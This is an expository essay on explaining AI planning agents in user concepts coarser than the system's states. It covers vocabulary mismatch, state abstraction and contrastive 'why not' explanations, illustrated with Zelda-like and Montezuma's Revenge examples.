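# Explaining an AI System in Concepts Coarser Than Its Own States

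## The user's concepts, the system's states and the map between them

Vocabulary mismatch occurs when an AI system and its user describe the same task in different terms, and the system's terms mean nothing to the user. The phrase comes from research on explaining the behavior of agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a typical case in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*. A program that plays an Atari game may work on pixels or the game's memory, while a person watching it thinks of skulls, ladders and keys. Similarly, a robot may run through a series of joint angles while its owner sees it pick up an object. If the owner asks why the robot did that, an explanation in joint angles would be accurate but wouldn't help the owner understand, while one in everyday words would have to leave out some detail.

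Much early work on explainable AI dealt with single decisions, such as a neural network's label for a photograph, and explained them by marking the parts of the input that most influenced the decision. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that this falls short for agents, because marking the pixels behind one action does not show how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim or how the agent will deal with the consequences. Explaining those things requires words for states, actions and consequences.

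### The agent and its game

A small video game will serve as the example throughout. It comes from Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, who define an agent by three components: a set S of system states, a set A of primitive actions, and a transition function T that gives, for any state and action, the state that follows. A system state is one complete configuration of the game as the agent or simulator represents it. A primitive action is the smallest choice open to the agent, here a single keystroke. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. (A plan is more modest: one fixed sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.)

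A simulator is a program that carries out T. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state. Verma and colleagues think it is fair to ask developers for one, since most already build and test their agents in simulators and can share a simulator while keeping the agent's internal software private. They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the agent has access to the whole state. Many real robots would meet neither assumption.

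The game resembles *The Legend of Zelda*. Its grid contains walls, a key, a door, the hero Link and the monster Ganon. Link must defeat Ganon and get the key, in either order, and then leave by the door. Ganon never moves, but Link loses if he walks into Ganon's cell. The player presses W, A, S and D to steer Link up, left, down and right. For example, W moves Link up one cell if he already faces up and the way is free, but only turns him if he faces another way. Pressing E defeats Ganon when Link is in a neighbouring cell and facing him. E also picks up the key.

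The person who watches has seven concepts, each of them true or false at any moment. Together they make up the user vocabulary.

| Concept | True when |
|---|---|
| at(object, cell) | the object is in that cell |
| wall(cell) | a wall fills the cell |
| clear(cell) | the cell holds no wall, no object and no player |
| next_to(thing) | Link is in a cell beside Ganon, the key or the door |
| alive(monster) | Ganon is undefeated |
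| has_key() | Link has the key |
| escaped() | Link is out and the game is over |

None of the user's seven concepts represents which way Link is facing. Verma and colleagues note this omission and add that the agent's keystroke-level policy depends on this information.

### The map f

Behind each concept stands a test, a small function that takes a system state and returns true or false. Run every test on a state s, keep the concepts that come out true, and the result is all that the person can say about s. That procedure is the map f:

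f(s) = the set of concepts true in s

A coarse state is the set of all system states that share one such description. (The papers usually call it an abstract state and call system states concrete or low-level.) The inverse map, f⁻¹, takes a description and returns every system state that fits it. Every coarse state contains at least one system state, so there are never more coarse states than system states, and usually there are far fewer.

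Suppose Link is in cell 6, Ganon is alive in cell 5 beside him, and Link has no key. The map f then gives at(Link, cell 6), at(Ganon, cell 5), alive(Ganon) and next_to(Ganon), along with the walls and the clear cells. Applying f⁻¹ to that description gives at least four system states, one for each direction Link might be facing. The direction is a missing distinction because it affects what happens but no user concept expresses it. E defeats Ganon for only one of the four directions.

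The map can also make a sequence of states shorter. Suppose Link starts with his back to Ganon, turns with one keystroke and strikes with the next. The simulator passes through three states, but the user's description changes only once, when Ganon disappears, because turning on the spot alters none of the seven concepts. Verma and colleagues drop repeated descriptions from their recordings and treat each remaining change as a sign of a capability, meaning something the agent can bring about through its own planning or policy, such as defeating Ganon.

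Most of the detail that f discards, such as the exact shade of a wall, can be lost without harm. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to tell which losses matter. They treat a set of yes-or-no concepts as a map like f and check, for each concept, whether removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. Their toy example has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, where an agent can stay or step left or right and earns a reward in the odd positions. The concept "even" sorts the positions into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and one action per group is enough, since the agent should stay in the first group and move in the second. The concept "divisible by three" leaves 1, 2 and 4 in one group, so the agent has to do the same thing in position 1, where it should stay, as in 2 and 4, where it should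 move. Its long-run reward drops from 9.5 to 9.1.

The agents that Raman and colleagues study choose their actions from the concepts alone, so a bad set of concepts makes them play worse. The Zelda agent acts on the full system state, so a distinction missing from the concepts doesn't affect its play, but the person gets an explanation that cannot include that distinction.

Besides being coarse, f may rely on faulty tests. Verma and colleagues give the case of a world of toy blocks in which "a is on b" counts as true whenever a is higher than b and directly above it. By that test, a is still on b when a third block sits between them. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, learn the tests from examples. A user supplies some states in which a concept holds and some in which it does not, and the researchers train a classifier for each concept, either on the game's states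 or on the activity inside the agent's own neural network. A trained classifier will sometimes misjudge a state. The user then receives a false description rather than an incomplete one, though the two may look the same to the user.

### Actions as preconditions and effects

To explain behaviour, a description also has to cover change. The usual notation is that of STRIPS, a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, and of its descendant PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An action in this form has two lists. Its preconditions must hold for the action to succeed, and its effects are what the action makes true or false. Here is the rule that Verma and colleagues' program worked out for fighting the monster, with the concept names of the table:

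```
defeat(player, monster, cell1, cell2)
  preconditions:  at(player, cell1), at(monster, cell2),
                  alive(monster), next_to(monster)
  effects:        not alive(monster), not at(monster, cell2),
                  clear(cell2), not next_to(monster)
```

In English, the rule is that if Ganon is alive and Link is in a cell beside him, Link can act so that Ganon is defeated and Ganon's cell is empty. The names in brackets are placeholders, so one rule covers every pair of neighbouring cells. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same, so if Link had the key before the fight, he still has it afterwards.

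The rule covers every system state that fits its preconditions, meaning every state that f⁻¹ returns for them, including those in which Link has his back turned. This can be true if the rule describes a capability, because Link can turn round first, but it would be false if the rule described the single keystroke E.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati favour this notation because it matches how people ordinarily talk about actions, in terms of what an action requires and what results from it. They warn that the same system can yield many different PDDL models, and that a program that invents its own symbols may produce a neat set of rules in terms that mean nothing to the user. The notation helps only if the user already uses its terms. In the approach they defend, the agent does not have to reason in these rules. It keeps whatever representation works best for it, and a separate program builds the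 rules afterwards for the explanation.

### Why people ask "why not"

People seldom want a full explanation of an action. They ask about it because they expected something else. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper that brings results from the social sciences to the design of AI systems, gives the general form of this contrastive question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if the questioner wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action.

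For an agent, Sreedharan and colleagues define the foil as an alternative plan that the user puts forward. The system answers by showing that this plan would fail or would cost more than the agent's own. In the Zelda game, a user might ask why Link walks around Ganon instead of straight ahead. The foil is the route through Ganon's cell, which loses the game. A foil can also be partial. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) observe in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that when a user asks why a plan leaves out some action, the foils are all the plans that contain that action.

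*Contrastive Explanation (2018)* distinguishes a foil, which could not have happened together with the fact, from a surrogate, which is a different event that did happen in another situation. In the question "Why did Link go left this time when he went right in the last game?", going right in the last game is the surrogate.

A contrastive question is also easier to answer, because the answer only needs to include what separates the two cases. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter this makes the explanations of agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs and desires. One such agent fetches its staff card on the way to making coffee in the office kitchen. When asked why, it lists six factors, including that it wants kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a better machine is out, and that it prefers the kitchen to the shop. When asked why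 it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it lists only that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. Winikoff also tested the answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more for them. Part of the preference may be due to the answers being shorter. However, he found no clear benefit from giving any explanation at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

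People often leave the foil out of their question. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton famously replied that that was where the money was, which answers "why banks and not other places?" when the questioner meant "why rob at all?". Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners infer the foil. Two hundred people read fifteen short scenes. One group judged which alternative a questioner had in mind, and three others judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the choice of foil, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So listeners seem to work out the foil with hindsight, from the event itself. Of four language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people's most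 common choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. These are not the newest models, but the result is a reason to let users state the foil, as Sreedharan and colleagues do.

### Three gaps between person and system

A user can fail to understand a system's action for several reasons, which call for different fixes. *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022), an Arizona State University dissertation, lists differences in what the user and the system know, differences in their ability to draw inferences, and vocabulary mismatch.

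A user who wrongly believes that Link needs the key before he can fight Ganon has every concept required but has misapplied one of them. Removing has_key from the fight's preconditions in the user's model corrects the mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory of explanation on cases like this, in which the system looks for changes to the person's model of the task that make the agent's plan the best one under that model.

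Another user knows all the rules but still cannot see that a route of thirty keystrokes is the shortest. This user has no false belief to correct, but needs help with the reasoning, such as a chance to ask about single steps or a simpler version of the problem. *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) takes the second approach, applying a series of simplifications to the agent's model.

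A user watches Link press E beside Ganon twice, and it works only once. No true statement in the seven concepts distinguishes the two moments, so the user cannot explain the difference, even with true beliefs and plenty of patience. This problem is vocabulary mismatch, and the other repairs cannot fix it because they presuppose that such a statement exists. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that model reconciliation assumes a vocabulary shared by person and system, which nobody can guarantee unless an expert wrote the system's model by hand. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns that for systems with superhuman abilities, even the whole human vocabulary may lack the words for a helpful explanation. Its proposed remedy, vocabulary reconciliation, covers adding concepts to the system's vocabulary, teaching new ones to the person, and resolving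 cases where the two use one word for different things.

Mistaking one gap for another can make the problem worse. Simplifying a model, often by removing detail, is a sensible way to help someone who cannot follow the reasoning. But if the model already lacks detail the person needs, simplifying it can leave them with even less.

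## How missing distinctions make explanations fail

"Pressing E defeats Ganon when Link is beside him" is a claim about a coarse state, which can include many system states, but the game always runs from one particular system state. A user can rely on the claim only if the game behaves similarly from all of those system states. How similar the behavior must be depends on the claim, and an explanation fails when its claims are stronger than its vocabulary can support.

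### When a coarse account is exact

Take a primitive action a, the transition function T, and the map f from system states to descriptions. An account of a in the user's words is exact when

for all system states s and s′: if f(s) = f(s′), then f(T(s, a)) = f(T(s′, a))

If two states have the same description, that action must lead from them to states that also share a description. The two starting states may differ in other ways, as long as the action doesn't turn any of those differences into something the user can name.

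A coarse account is a rule that takes the description before an action and returns the description after it. The rule works only if any two states that share a description before the action also share one afterward. Otherwise, it would need two outputs for one input. When this condition holds, anyone with a simulator can work out the rule by picking any state that fits the description, running the action and describing the result. If the condition holds for every action, it also holds for sequences of actions, because states with matching descriptions before each step still have matching descriptions after it.

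Sreedharan and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a user-level model. Applying the model's version of an action to the description of a state must give the description of the next state that the simulator returns. The action's cost must match too, and an action that fails in the simulator must fail in the model. They require this only in a region around the agent's plan and the foil, because an answer about two routes past a monster need not hold in the rest of the game. If the region covers every state that two plans pass through, the plan that is better in the simulator is also better in the user-level model.

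An exact model provably exists for any finite set of states and actions. The proof invents one concept for each state, true only in that state. Nobody thinks in such concepts, so the result won't help a user. But it shows that symbols and rules can describe any such system exactly, so the problem is that a particular person's vocabulary may lack the concepts needed to do so.

The seven concepts of the Zelda game fail the condition for all five keys because they leave out the direction Link is facing. That direction determines what E does to Ganon and whether W, A, S or D moves Link or only turns him.

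### Eight system states behind one description

Link's direction is a mild problem, since he can always turn. A worse one would arise if his sword held a single charge. (This variant is invented; the sword has no charge in the game that Verma and colleagues used.) Any swing uses up the charge, whether or not it hits, and nothing in the game restores it. Picking up the key doesn't use the charge, although the player also presses E to do it. The user's seven concepts stay the same, so none of them covers the charge.

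When Ganon is alive and Link is beside him, Link may face any of four directions and his sword may be charged or spent, so this one coarse state covers eight system states.

| Link's situation | System states | Pressing E now | Can Link defeat Ganon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing Ganon, sword charged | 1 | defeats Ganon | yes |
| Facing another way, sword charged | 3 | wastes the charge | yes, if he turns first |
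| Facing Ganon, sword spent | 1 | does nothing | no |
| Facing another way, sword spent | 3 | does nothing | no |

The keystroke works in one of the eight states, while the capability "Link can defeat Ganon" holds in four. An explanation in terms of capabilities doesn't need to distinguish which direction Link is facing, because he can correct it, but it still needs to distinguish whether his sword is full, because he can't refill it.

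The difference comes from a property that Verma and colleagues call local connectivity. A map f has local connectivity if, for any two system states that share a coarse state, some sequence of primitive actions leads from each to the other. The four directions in the original game meet this condition, since a single keystroke turns Link from any direction to any other. The eight states of the variant don't, because Link can get from a charged state to a spent one by swinging at the air but can't get back.

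The definition of local connectivity doesn't limit the route between states. If there were a recharging stone in a far corner of the map, Link could leave Ganon, recharge and return to the same cell, so all eight states would be connected again. "Link can defeat Ganon" would then be true from every one of them, though it might take fifty keystrokes from a spent state. Local connectivity therefore supports claims about what is possible, but not about how much effort it takes.

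A capability is realizable if, from every system state that fits its preconditions, some sequence of primitive actions reaches a state that fits its effects. The sequence may differ from state to state. This is much weaker than exactness, which requires one fixed action to produce the same described result from every matching state. The rule for fighting Ganon is realizable in the original game but not in the variant, where no sequence of keystrokes works from the four spent states. A capability can be realizable even if the agent's own policy would never choose the right keys.

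With local connectivity, one success is enough to establish a capability for a whole coarse state. Suppose Link has defeated Ganon once, starting from system state s. From any other state with the same description, he can reach s and then repeat what he did. Verma and colleagues rely on this when they prove that the capabilities their program reports are realizable. But a capability can be realizable without local connectivity. Link can walk to the key from all eight states of the variant if the way is open, because walking doesn't need a charged sword.

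*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) sets a similar standard for descriptions written in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions. Under its definition, a sound abstraction meets two requirements. First, if the high-level description implies that a sequence of actions can be carried out and brings about some condition, then some detailed version of that sequence must be possible and bring about that condition. Second, if a detailed version of a high-level action can occur, the high-level description must allow for it. Violations of both requirements occur in the Zelda variant.

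### How the failures look to the user

Suppose Link faces Ganon with a spent sword, and pressing E does nothing. The user asks why. Sreedharan and colleagues look for an answer that names a precondition of the action that was false at the time. But the same description was also true of a state in which E worked, so no concept, or combination of concepts built with "and", "or" and "not", can serve as the reason. Their search for a precondition can detect this, because it runs out of candidates. Replaying the failure may not help either. They point out that a demonstration takes effort to watch and may leave the viewer unable to tell why the move was invalid.

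A coarse description can make a system look arbitrary even when the system has no randomness. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a small example. An agent in state 1 can choose action a, which leads to state 2a, or action b, which leads to state 2b. The coarse description merges 2a and 2b. If the agent then chooses a, it moves to state 3 from 2a but to state 4 from 2b, and the reward is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. What happens next therefore depends on the past as well as on the current description and action, so the description has lost the Markov property.

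One could instead tell the user the probability that E works, but that probability depends on how the grouped states are weighted. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation on how learning agents can group states, Abel (2020) builds the coarse version of a system by taking a weighted average over the states in each group. The weights must add up to one, but the grouping doesn't otherwise determine them. If all eight Zelda states count equally, E defeats Ganon with probability 1/8. If the weights reflect when a competent agent presses E beside Ganon, the probability is 1, because such an agent presses it only when it will work. Both averages are correct, but a user who hears either one without the weighting may mistake a result of the chosen weights for a fact about the sword.

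Remembering what happened earlier sometimes helps. In Vereecken and colleagues' example, anyone who knows the previous action can predict the next result. A user who has watched Link swing at the air could work out that the sword is used up. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest handling such cases with concepts that depend on a stretch of play instead of a single moment. "Has already swung" would be one, but it only helps if the user has noticed that swings matter.

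It's worse when the user gets a false reason. Suppose that in the recorded games Link's sword is always charged when he reaches Ganon without the key and always spent when he reaches him with it, because he wastes the charge only while fetching the key. The concept has_key then perfectly separates the successes from the failures. A program looking for an explanation in those recordings would report that Link can't defeat Ganon while holding the key. But he can, if he fetches it without swinging his sword on the way. One recorded fight of that kind would refute the rule, but the recordings don't contain one.

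A rule like this can be very hard for the user to give up. Somebody who believes it will send Link to fight before he fetches the key, see him win, and count that as evidence. Sreedharan and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily feed the user's confirmation biases. Overlapping concepts are also common. When Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to list concepts for two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, many of the answers were correlated and described similar or even identical things. This overlap is harmless if one of the concepts is the real cause and the rest are near synonyms. But if the real cause is missing from the list, a correlated concept can take its place, and the explanation will look just as good.

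The same missing distinction also prevents an accurate description of what Link can do. Adding a precondition to "Link can defeat Ganon" doesn't help, because no available concept excludes the spent states without also excluding charged ones. If the description keeps the capability, it is false in half the states it covers, but if it drops the capability, a user would conclude that the game is unwinnable, since Link has to defeat Ganon to win. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, show more generally that simple ways of abstracting a solvable problem into a STRIPS-like language can produce a model with no solution or one whose solutions are wrong. One of the operations they study is removing predicates, which is what happens when the user lacks a concept.

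Srivastava and colleagues also borrow angelic nondeterminism, an idea from hierarchical planning that helps separate harmless gaps from harmful ones. A description may leave the result of an action open. If the agent can choose the result it wants, the openness is angelic, and a planner can count on the good outcome. The direction Link faces is angelic because he can turn before he strikes, but the charge isn't, because earlier events have already settled it.

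Finally, some actions disappear from the account. One is turning on the spot, so a user who asks why Link pressed A before E may think he was dithering. This hardly matters at the level of capabilities, where the turn becomes a step within "defeat Ganon". Losing a wasted swing matters more. The description is the same before and after the swing, so a program that drops repeated descriptions, as the one by Verma and colleagues does, omits the keystroke that made the game unwinnable. When Link later stands beside Ganon and can't win, the user's account doesn't include the event that explains why.

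### What a coarse description can preserve

Exact equivalence is a strict requirement. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that methods that merge only identical situations cannot merge any in an environment where no two are exactly alike. A coarse description may still preserve something weaker than exact equivalence, and what it preserves determines what an explanation can truthfully include.

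Abel presents a scheme from 2006 by Lihong Li and colleagues, who sorted the ways of grouping states by what the states in a group must have in common. Several of the conditions use the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows some policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. From the strictest condition to the loosest:

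| What grouped states must share | What an explanation can say of the whole group |
|---|---|
| the reward for each action and the chance of reaching each other group (the dynamics) | what each action leads to |
| the value of each action under every policy | how good each action is for any given way of playing on |
| the value of each action under the best policy | which action is better, and by how much |
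| the best action and its value | what to do and how well it will turn out |
| the best action only | what to do |

A grouping that meets one condition also meets every condition below it. The right-hand column follows from the conditions and isn't part of Li's scheme, but it shows how much a description must preserve to answer a "why not" question. The system can tell a user what the foil would lead to only if the description preserves the dynamics, and how much worse the foil is only if it preserves action values. If the description preserves only the best action, the system can still say that the foil is no better than the agent's choice, but that does little to explain why.

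In the Zelda variant, the user's description of the game can support a sound recommendation but not a prediction of the outcome. Suppose the user thinks in terms of capabilities and only winning counts. "Attack Ganon" is then a best move in all eight states, because it keeps the game winnable with a charged sword and no other move does better with a spent one. But the states differ in value, since good play leads to a win from only four of them. A user who hears that attacking is the best move therefore can't infer from the description that it will work.

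Even the recommendation fails at the level of keystrokes. When the sword is charged, the best key is E if Link faces Ganon and a turning key if he doesn't, but the user's seven concepts merge these two cases. Vereecken and colleagues prove that any policy defined on coarse states must give each action the same probability in all the states merged into one coarse state. Therefore, no list of rules of the form "in this situation, press that key", however long, can describe the Zelda agent in those seven concepts. Raman and colleagues check their concepts for this defect by testing whether merged states call for different actions. Passing this check guarantees only the bottom row of the table.

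Grouping states by best action alone, as in the bottom row, has another problem. Li and colleagues proved that the first four kinds of grouping preserve the best policy, but that this one doesn't always. The best policy can still be written down with one action per group. However, when the group's dynamics and rewards are averaged over states with very different prospects, someone who works out the best action from those averages may choose the wrong one. Users do this whenever they go beyond the advice and reason about what else might work.

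Near misses are easier to live with, and there is some mathematics on how much they cost. Suppose the states in each group have action values that differ by at most ε. Abel gives a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by acting on the groups instead of the full states:

loss ≤ 2ε · RMax / (1 − γ)²

RMax is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If RMax = 1 and ε = 0.01, then with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 2, and the largest total reward possible is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 200, which is useless because the largest total possible is only 100. The Zelda agent loses no reward this way because it acts on full system states. For explanations, the bound limits how badly a user could do by following the best advice their concepts can express, and in long tasks it is of little use unless ε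 is tiny.

"Close enough" is also not transitive. State 1 may be within ε of state 2, and state 2 within ε of state 3, while states 1 and 3 are more than ε apart. Chaining similar pairs together can therefore produce a group whose members have little in common. Abel also lists a version that avoids this by sorting action values into fixed intervals and grouping states only if, for each action, their values fall in the same interval.

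### Leaving out detail that doesn't matter

It would be fair to object that omitting differences can't by itself make a coarse description faulty, because every useful explanation leaves things out. People don't want a description of every pixel, for example. Sreedharan and colleagues name only one missing precondition even when several are missing, following research that found people value selective explanations.

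The objection is right about omission in general, and Abel gives a good example of an omission that does no harm. An agent on a grid has to walk down a wide hallway to the exit at the far end. Its left-right position doesn't affect the best route. Recording only its distance along the hallway reduces N × M states to M and still tracks that distance exactly, because each step forward changes it by one and steps sideways leave it unchanged.

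The same hallway shows that an inexact description can also be harmless. Suppose the description merges the cells of only one row. A step forward from that row may land in any cell of the next, depending on the sideways position that the description has dropped, so the exactness condition fails. Abel calls such a model wrong but potentially useful, since the agent should keep walking forward whichever cell it lands in. Dropping the sideways position everywhere makes the description exact again, so exactness can sometimes be restored by removing concepts as well as by adding them.

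What matters, then, is whether the omitted difference changes the answer to the question at hand. For any question about the agent, one can ask whether all the system states behind the user's description give the same answer. If they do, the omission is harmless for that question, whatever else it hides. With Link beside Ganon in the variant:

| Question | Does Link's direction change the answer? | Does the sword's charge change the answer? |
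|---|---|---|
| Will pressing E now defeat Ganon? | yes | yes |
| Can Link defeat Ganon? | no | yes |
| Can Link walk to the key? | no | no |

Whether a vocabulary is adequate depends on what the user asks. The seven concepts are enough for a user who only asks where Link can walk, but not when the same user asks about the fight.

An explainer who gives a short version by choice can add detail when the listener asks for it. A mechanic who says "the battery is flat" can go on to talk about the alternator, as long as the customer knows what an alternator is or is willing to learn. But when the user lacks the concepts to draw a distinction, the explainer can't express it in the user's present vocabulary, however often the user asks.

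Users also can't easily notice that this has happened, because all eight states look the same to them. They can't check whether the answer they received depends on something they can't name. Their only hint is a repeated surprise, such as E working once and failing the next time, and in the case of the key and the sword they might not get even that. Anyone with a simulator can check by setting it to different system states that fit the same description, running the same actions from each, and seeing whether the answers agree.

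## Answering "why not" questions in the user's concepts

An answer to a "why not" question only has to cover how the agent's choice differs from the foil, the alternative the user asked about. Sreedharan and colleagues use this in their work on vocabulary mismatch (ICLR 2022), where their program needs only the part of the task description, in the user's terms, that rules out the foil.

Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which Panama Joe crosses rooms full of traps. In the first room, he starts on the highest platform and has to get a key on the left. In the agent's plan, which has a total cost of 20, he goes down to the lowest platform, jumps over a skull and climbs a ladder to the key. A user might ask why Joe doesn't just walk left through the skull. Another might ask why he doesn't attack it, an action the researchers added for the example.

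The program first runs the foil in the simulator. Walking into the skull kills Joe, so that foil fails. Attacking the skull works but has a much higher action cost than jumping. Every action in a foil could also work without getting Joe to the key, so the program adds a final action that works only in goal states. Missing the goal then counts as a failed action. If the foil is as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it. The program doesn't need the user's concepts until the user wants a reason.

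"Joe can't walk left because there is a skull" is a fact about the game, and it would be true even if the agent had never taken the skull into account. A user who mistakes it for the agent's reasoning may credit the agent with an understanding it lacks. Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish explaining why one course of action is better than another from explaining how the system came to choose it, and they consider this kind of method well suited to the first. One check they suggest for the second is to alter the concept in the current state and see whether the agent then acts differently.

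### From examples to a local model

The method depends on classifiers that detect whether each concept is true in a system state. For each concept in Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues collected around 600 states in which it was true and about twice as many in which it was false. They trained the classifiers on 70% of these states and tested them on the rest, using the raw bytes of the game's memory as input. The classifiers' average accuracy was 99.72%, and the lowest was 98.57%.

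These figures are better than an ordinary user could expect. Scripts labelled the examples by reading particular bytes of memory, so the classifiers were relearning rules a programmer had already written. A person labelling screenshots would supply far fewer examples, and Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe learning concepts from a handful of examples as an open problem.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how a program could use these classifiers to learn a rule for every action. The program starts by treating every concept as a precondition of the action. It then samples many states, tries the action in each, and drops any concept that was false when the action worked. The action's effects are the concepts that change when it is carried out. If the vocabulary is incomplete, the finished model will accept every plan that works in the simulator, but also some that fail there. A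 foil that works in the model but fails in the simulator therefore shows that the vocabulary is missing something.

Learning every rule is expensive when there are many actions, and a single question involves only a few of them. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore learn just the part that the question calls for, and only for states near the plan and the foil. Their sampler picks a state on one of the two routes and takes random actions from there for a limited number of steps. (Other methods answer a foil by restoring detail to a simplified model, but they need a detailed symbolic model to begin with.)

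### Finding the missing precondition

When a foil fails, the program finds the first action that failed and the state it failed in. If the cause is a missing precondition that the user has a concept for, that concept must have been false in that state. The candidates are therefore all the concepts that were false there.

The program then samples other states and tries the same action. If it works in a state where a candidate is false, that candidate can't be a precondition, and the program strikes it out. If the candidate is true in that state, it stays on the list, but this doesn't prove that the action needs it. The program ignores states where the action fails. Here is an invented run for "move left" with four candidates:

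| State | Does "move left" work? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest platform, skull just to the left | no (this is where the foil failed) | no skull on the left; on the top platform; on a ladder; has the key |
| Top platform, no skull nearby | yes | no skull on the left; on the top platform |
| Halfway up a ladder | no, so it doesn't count | no change |
| Lowest platform, skull behind Joe | yes | no skull on the left |

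The user learns that Joe can move left only when there is no skull on his left, and that a skull was there. If several candidates remain when the program has used up its sample budget, it reports one of them.

If the user had never mentioned skulls, the last row would leave no candidates. Sreedharan and colleagues treat having no remaining candidates as a sign that the vocabulary is insufficient, because no single concept on the user's list separates the failure from the successes. The program can then ask for more concepts instead of giving a bad answer.

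The list can also end up empty because the rule joins two concepts with "or". In the full game, touching a skull is safe if Joe has a sword, so Sreedharan and Kambhampati write the precondition as "not next to skull or has sword". A state in which Joe has a sword and walks into a skull rules out "not next to skull", and a state with no skull and no sword rules out "has sword". The list is then empty, even though the user has both concepts.

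The remedy is to add "not next to skull or has sword" to the list as a single concept. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a program can always rewrite a precondition this way, as long as the user's concepts can express it, and point out that this requires no effort from the user. It does take more computation, because ten concepts, each of which can appear plain, negated or not at all, give 59,048 possible "or" combinations. In their experiments they added only the negation of each concept, which doubled the list.

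### Foils that work but cost more

Attacking the skull doesn't fail, so there is no missing precondition to find. The program has to show that the foil costs more than the plan, again in terms of the user's concepts. Its building block is a lower bound:

C(concepts, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where all those concepts are true

For example, "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500" is enough to rule out a foil when the whole plan costs 20. The program needs a lower bound like this for each step of the foil, and the bounds must add up to more than the plan's cost. To keep the explanation short, it starts with one concept per step, choosing the true concept with the highest lower bound. If the total is too low, it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on.

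In one version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, every action costs 1 except pushing the box from a pink cell, which costs 10. Suppose the plan costs 14 and the foil has eight steps, one of them a push from a pink cell. Without the concept "on a pink cell", the program may be able to show only that each step costs at least 1, for a total of at least 8. With the concept, it can show that the foil costs 17, and the user learns why the shorter route is worse.

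The program also signals that the vocabulary is insufficient if the bounds are still too low once it has allowed as many concepts per step as the vocabulary contains. This signal is less dependable than an empty list of preconditions. A combination of thirty concepts may fit only one of the sampled states, and the lowest cost is then just the cost in that state. The search can therefore succeed with an explanation that amounts to "in exactly this situation, it costs 10", when a request for a better concept would have been more useful.

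Sampling can also make the bounds too high, but never too low. If the sampler misses the states with the lowest cost, the minimum over its 750 samples will be above the true minimum. Further samples might therefore refute the claim "at least 10".

### How much one supporting sample is worth

Since a surviving candidate may be there by luck, Sreedharan and colleagues calculate how likely it is to be a real precondition. Let q be the probability before a new sample, and let p be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. Now the action works in a new state, and the concept is true there. If the concept is a precondition, it had to be true, so the probability of this observation was 1. If it isn't, they assume that it turns up in states where the action works just as often as anywhere else, so the probability was p. For classifiers that make no mistakes, Bayes' rule gives

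new probability = q / (q + p · (1 − q))

With an even prior, q = 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + p). After one supporting sample, the probability for a concept that is true in 20% of states rises from 0.5 to 0.83. For a concept that is true in 95% of states, it rises only to 0.51, because the concept would very probably have been true in the new state anyway. If the samples are independent, ten raise the second concept's probability to 0.63 and fifty raise it to 0.93.

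This explains why, for one foil in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the program found the correct precondition but gave it a probability of only 0.511. The missing preconditions in that room were all negations, such as "no skull on the left" or "not on the rope". The concepts they negate were true in between 0.05% and 20.6% of sampled states, so the negations were true in at least 79.4%. By the formula above, a single sample gives 0.511 when a concept is true in about 96% of states.

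The match is only rough. Thirty independent samples should already have brought a concept of that kind to about 0.79, and the program had a budget of 500. An even more common concept, or a few classifier errors, could explain the difference. Sreedharan and colleagues call 0.511 their lowest value, yet their appendix gives a mean of 0.504 for the three foils in that room. These can't both be right, but both are close to even odds. A foil that depended on a rarer concept, in the game's fourth level, reached 0.86.

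So the program got the right answer by elimination. It had ruled out all the other candidates after about 100 samples, but its confidence in the answer had hardly risen. This matters because Sreedharan and colleagues want the system to withhold any explanation if its confidence in it is below a chosen threshold. They suggest setting the threshold according to the harm a wrong explanation would do, including the loss of trust. A threshold of 0.9 would have blocked all four correct answers in Montezuma's Revenge.

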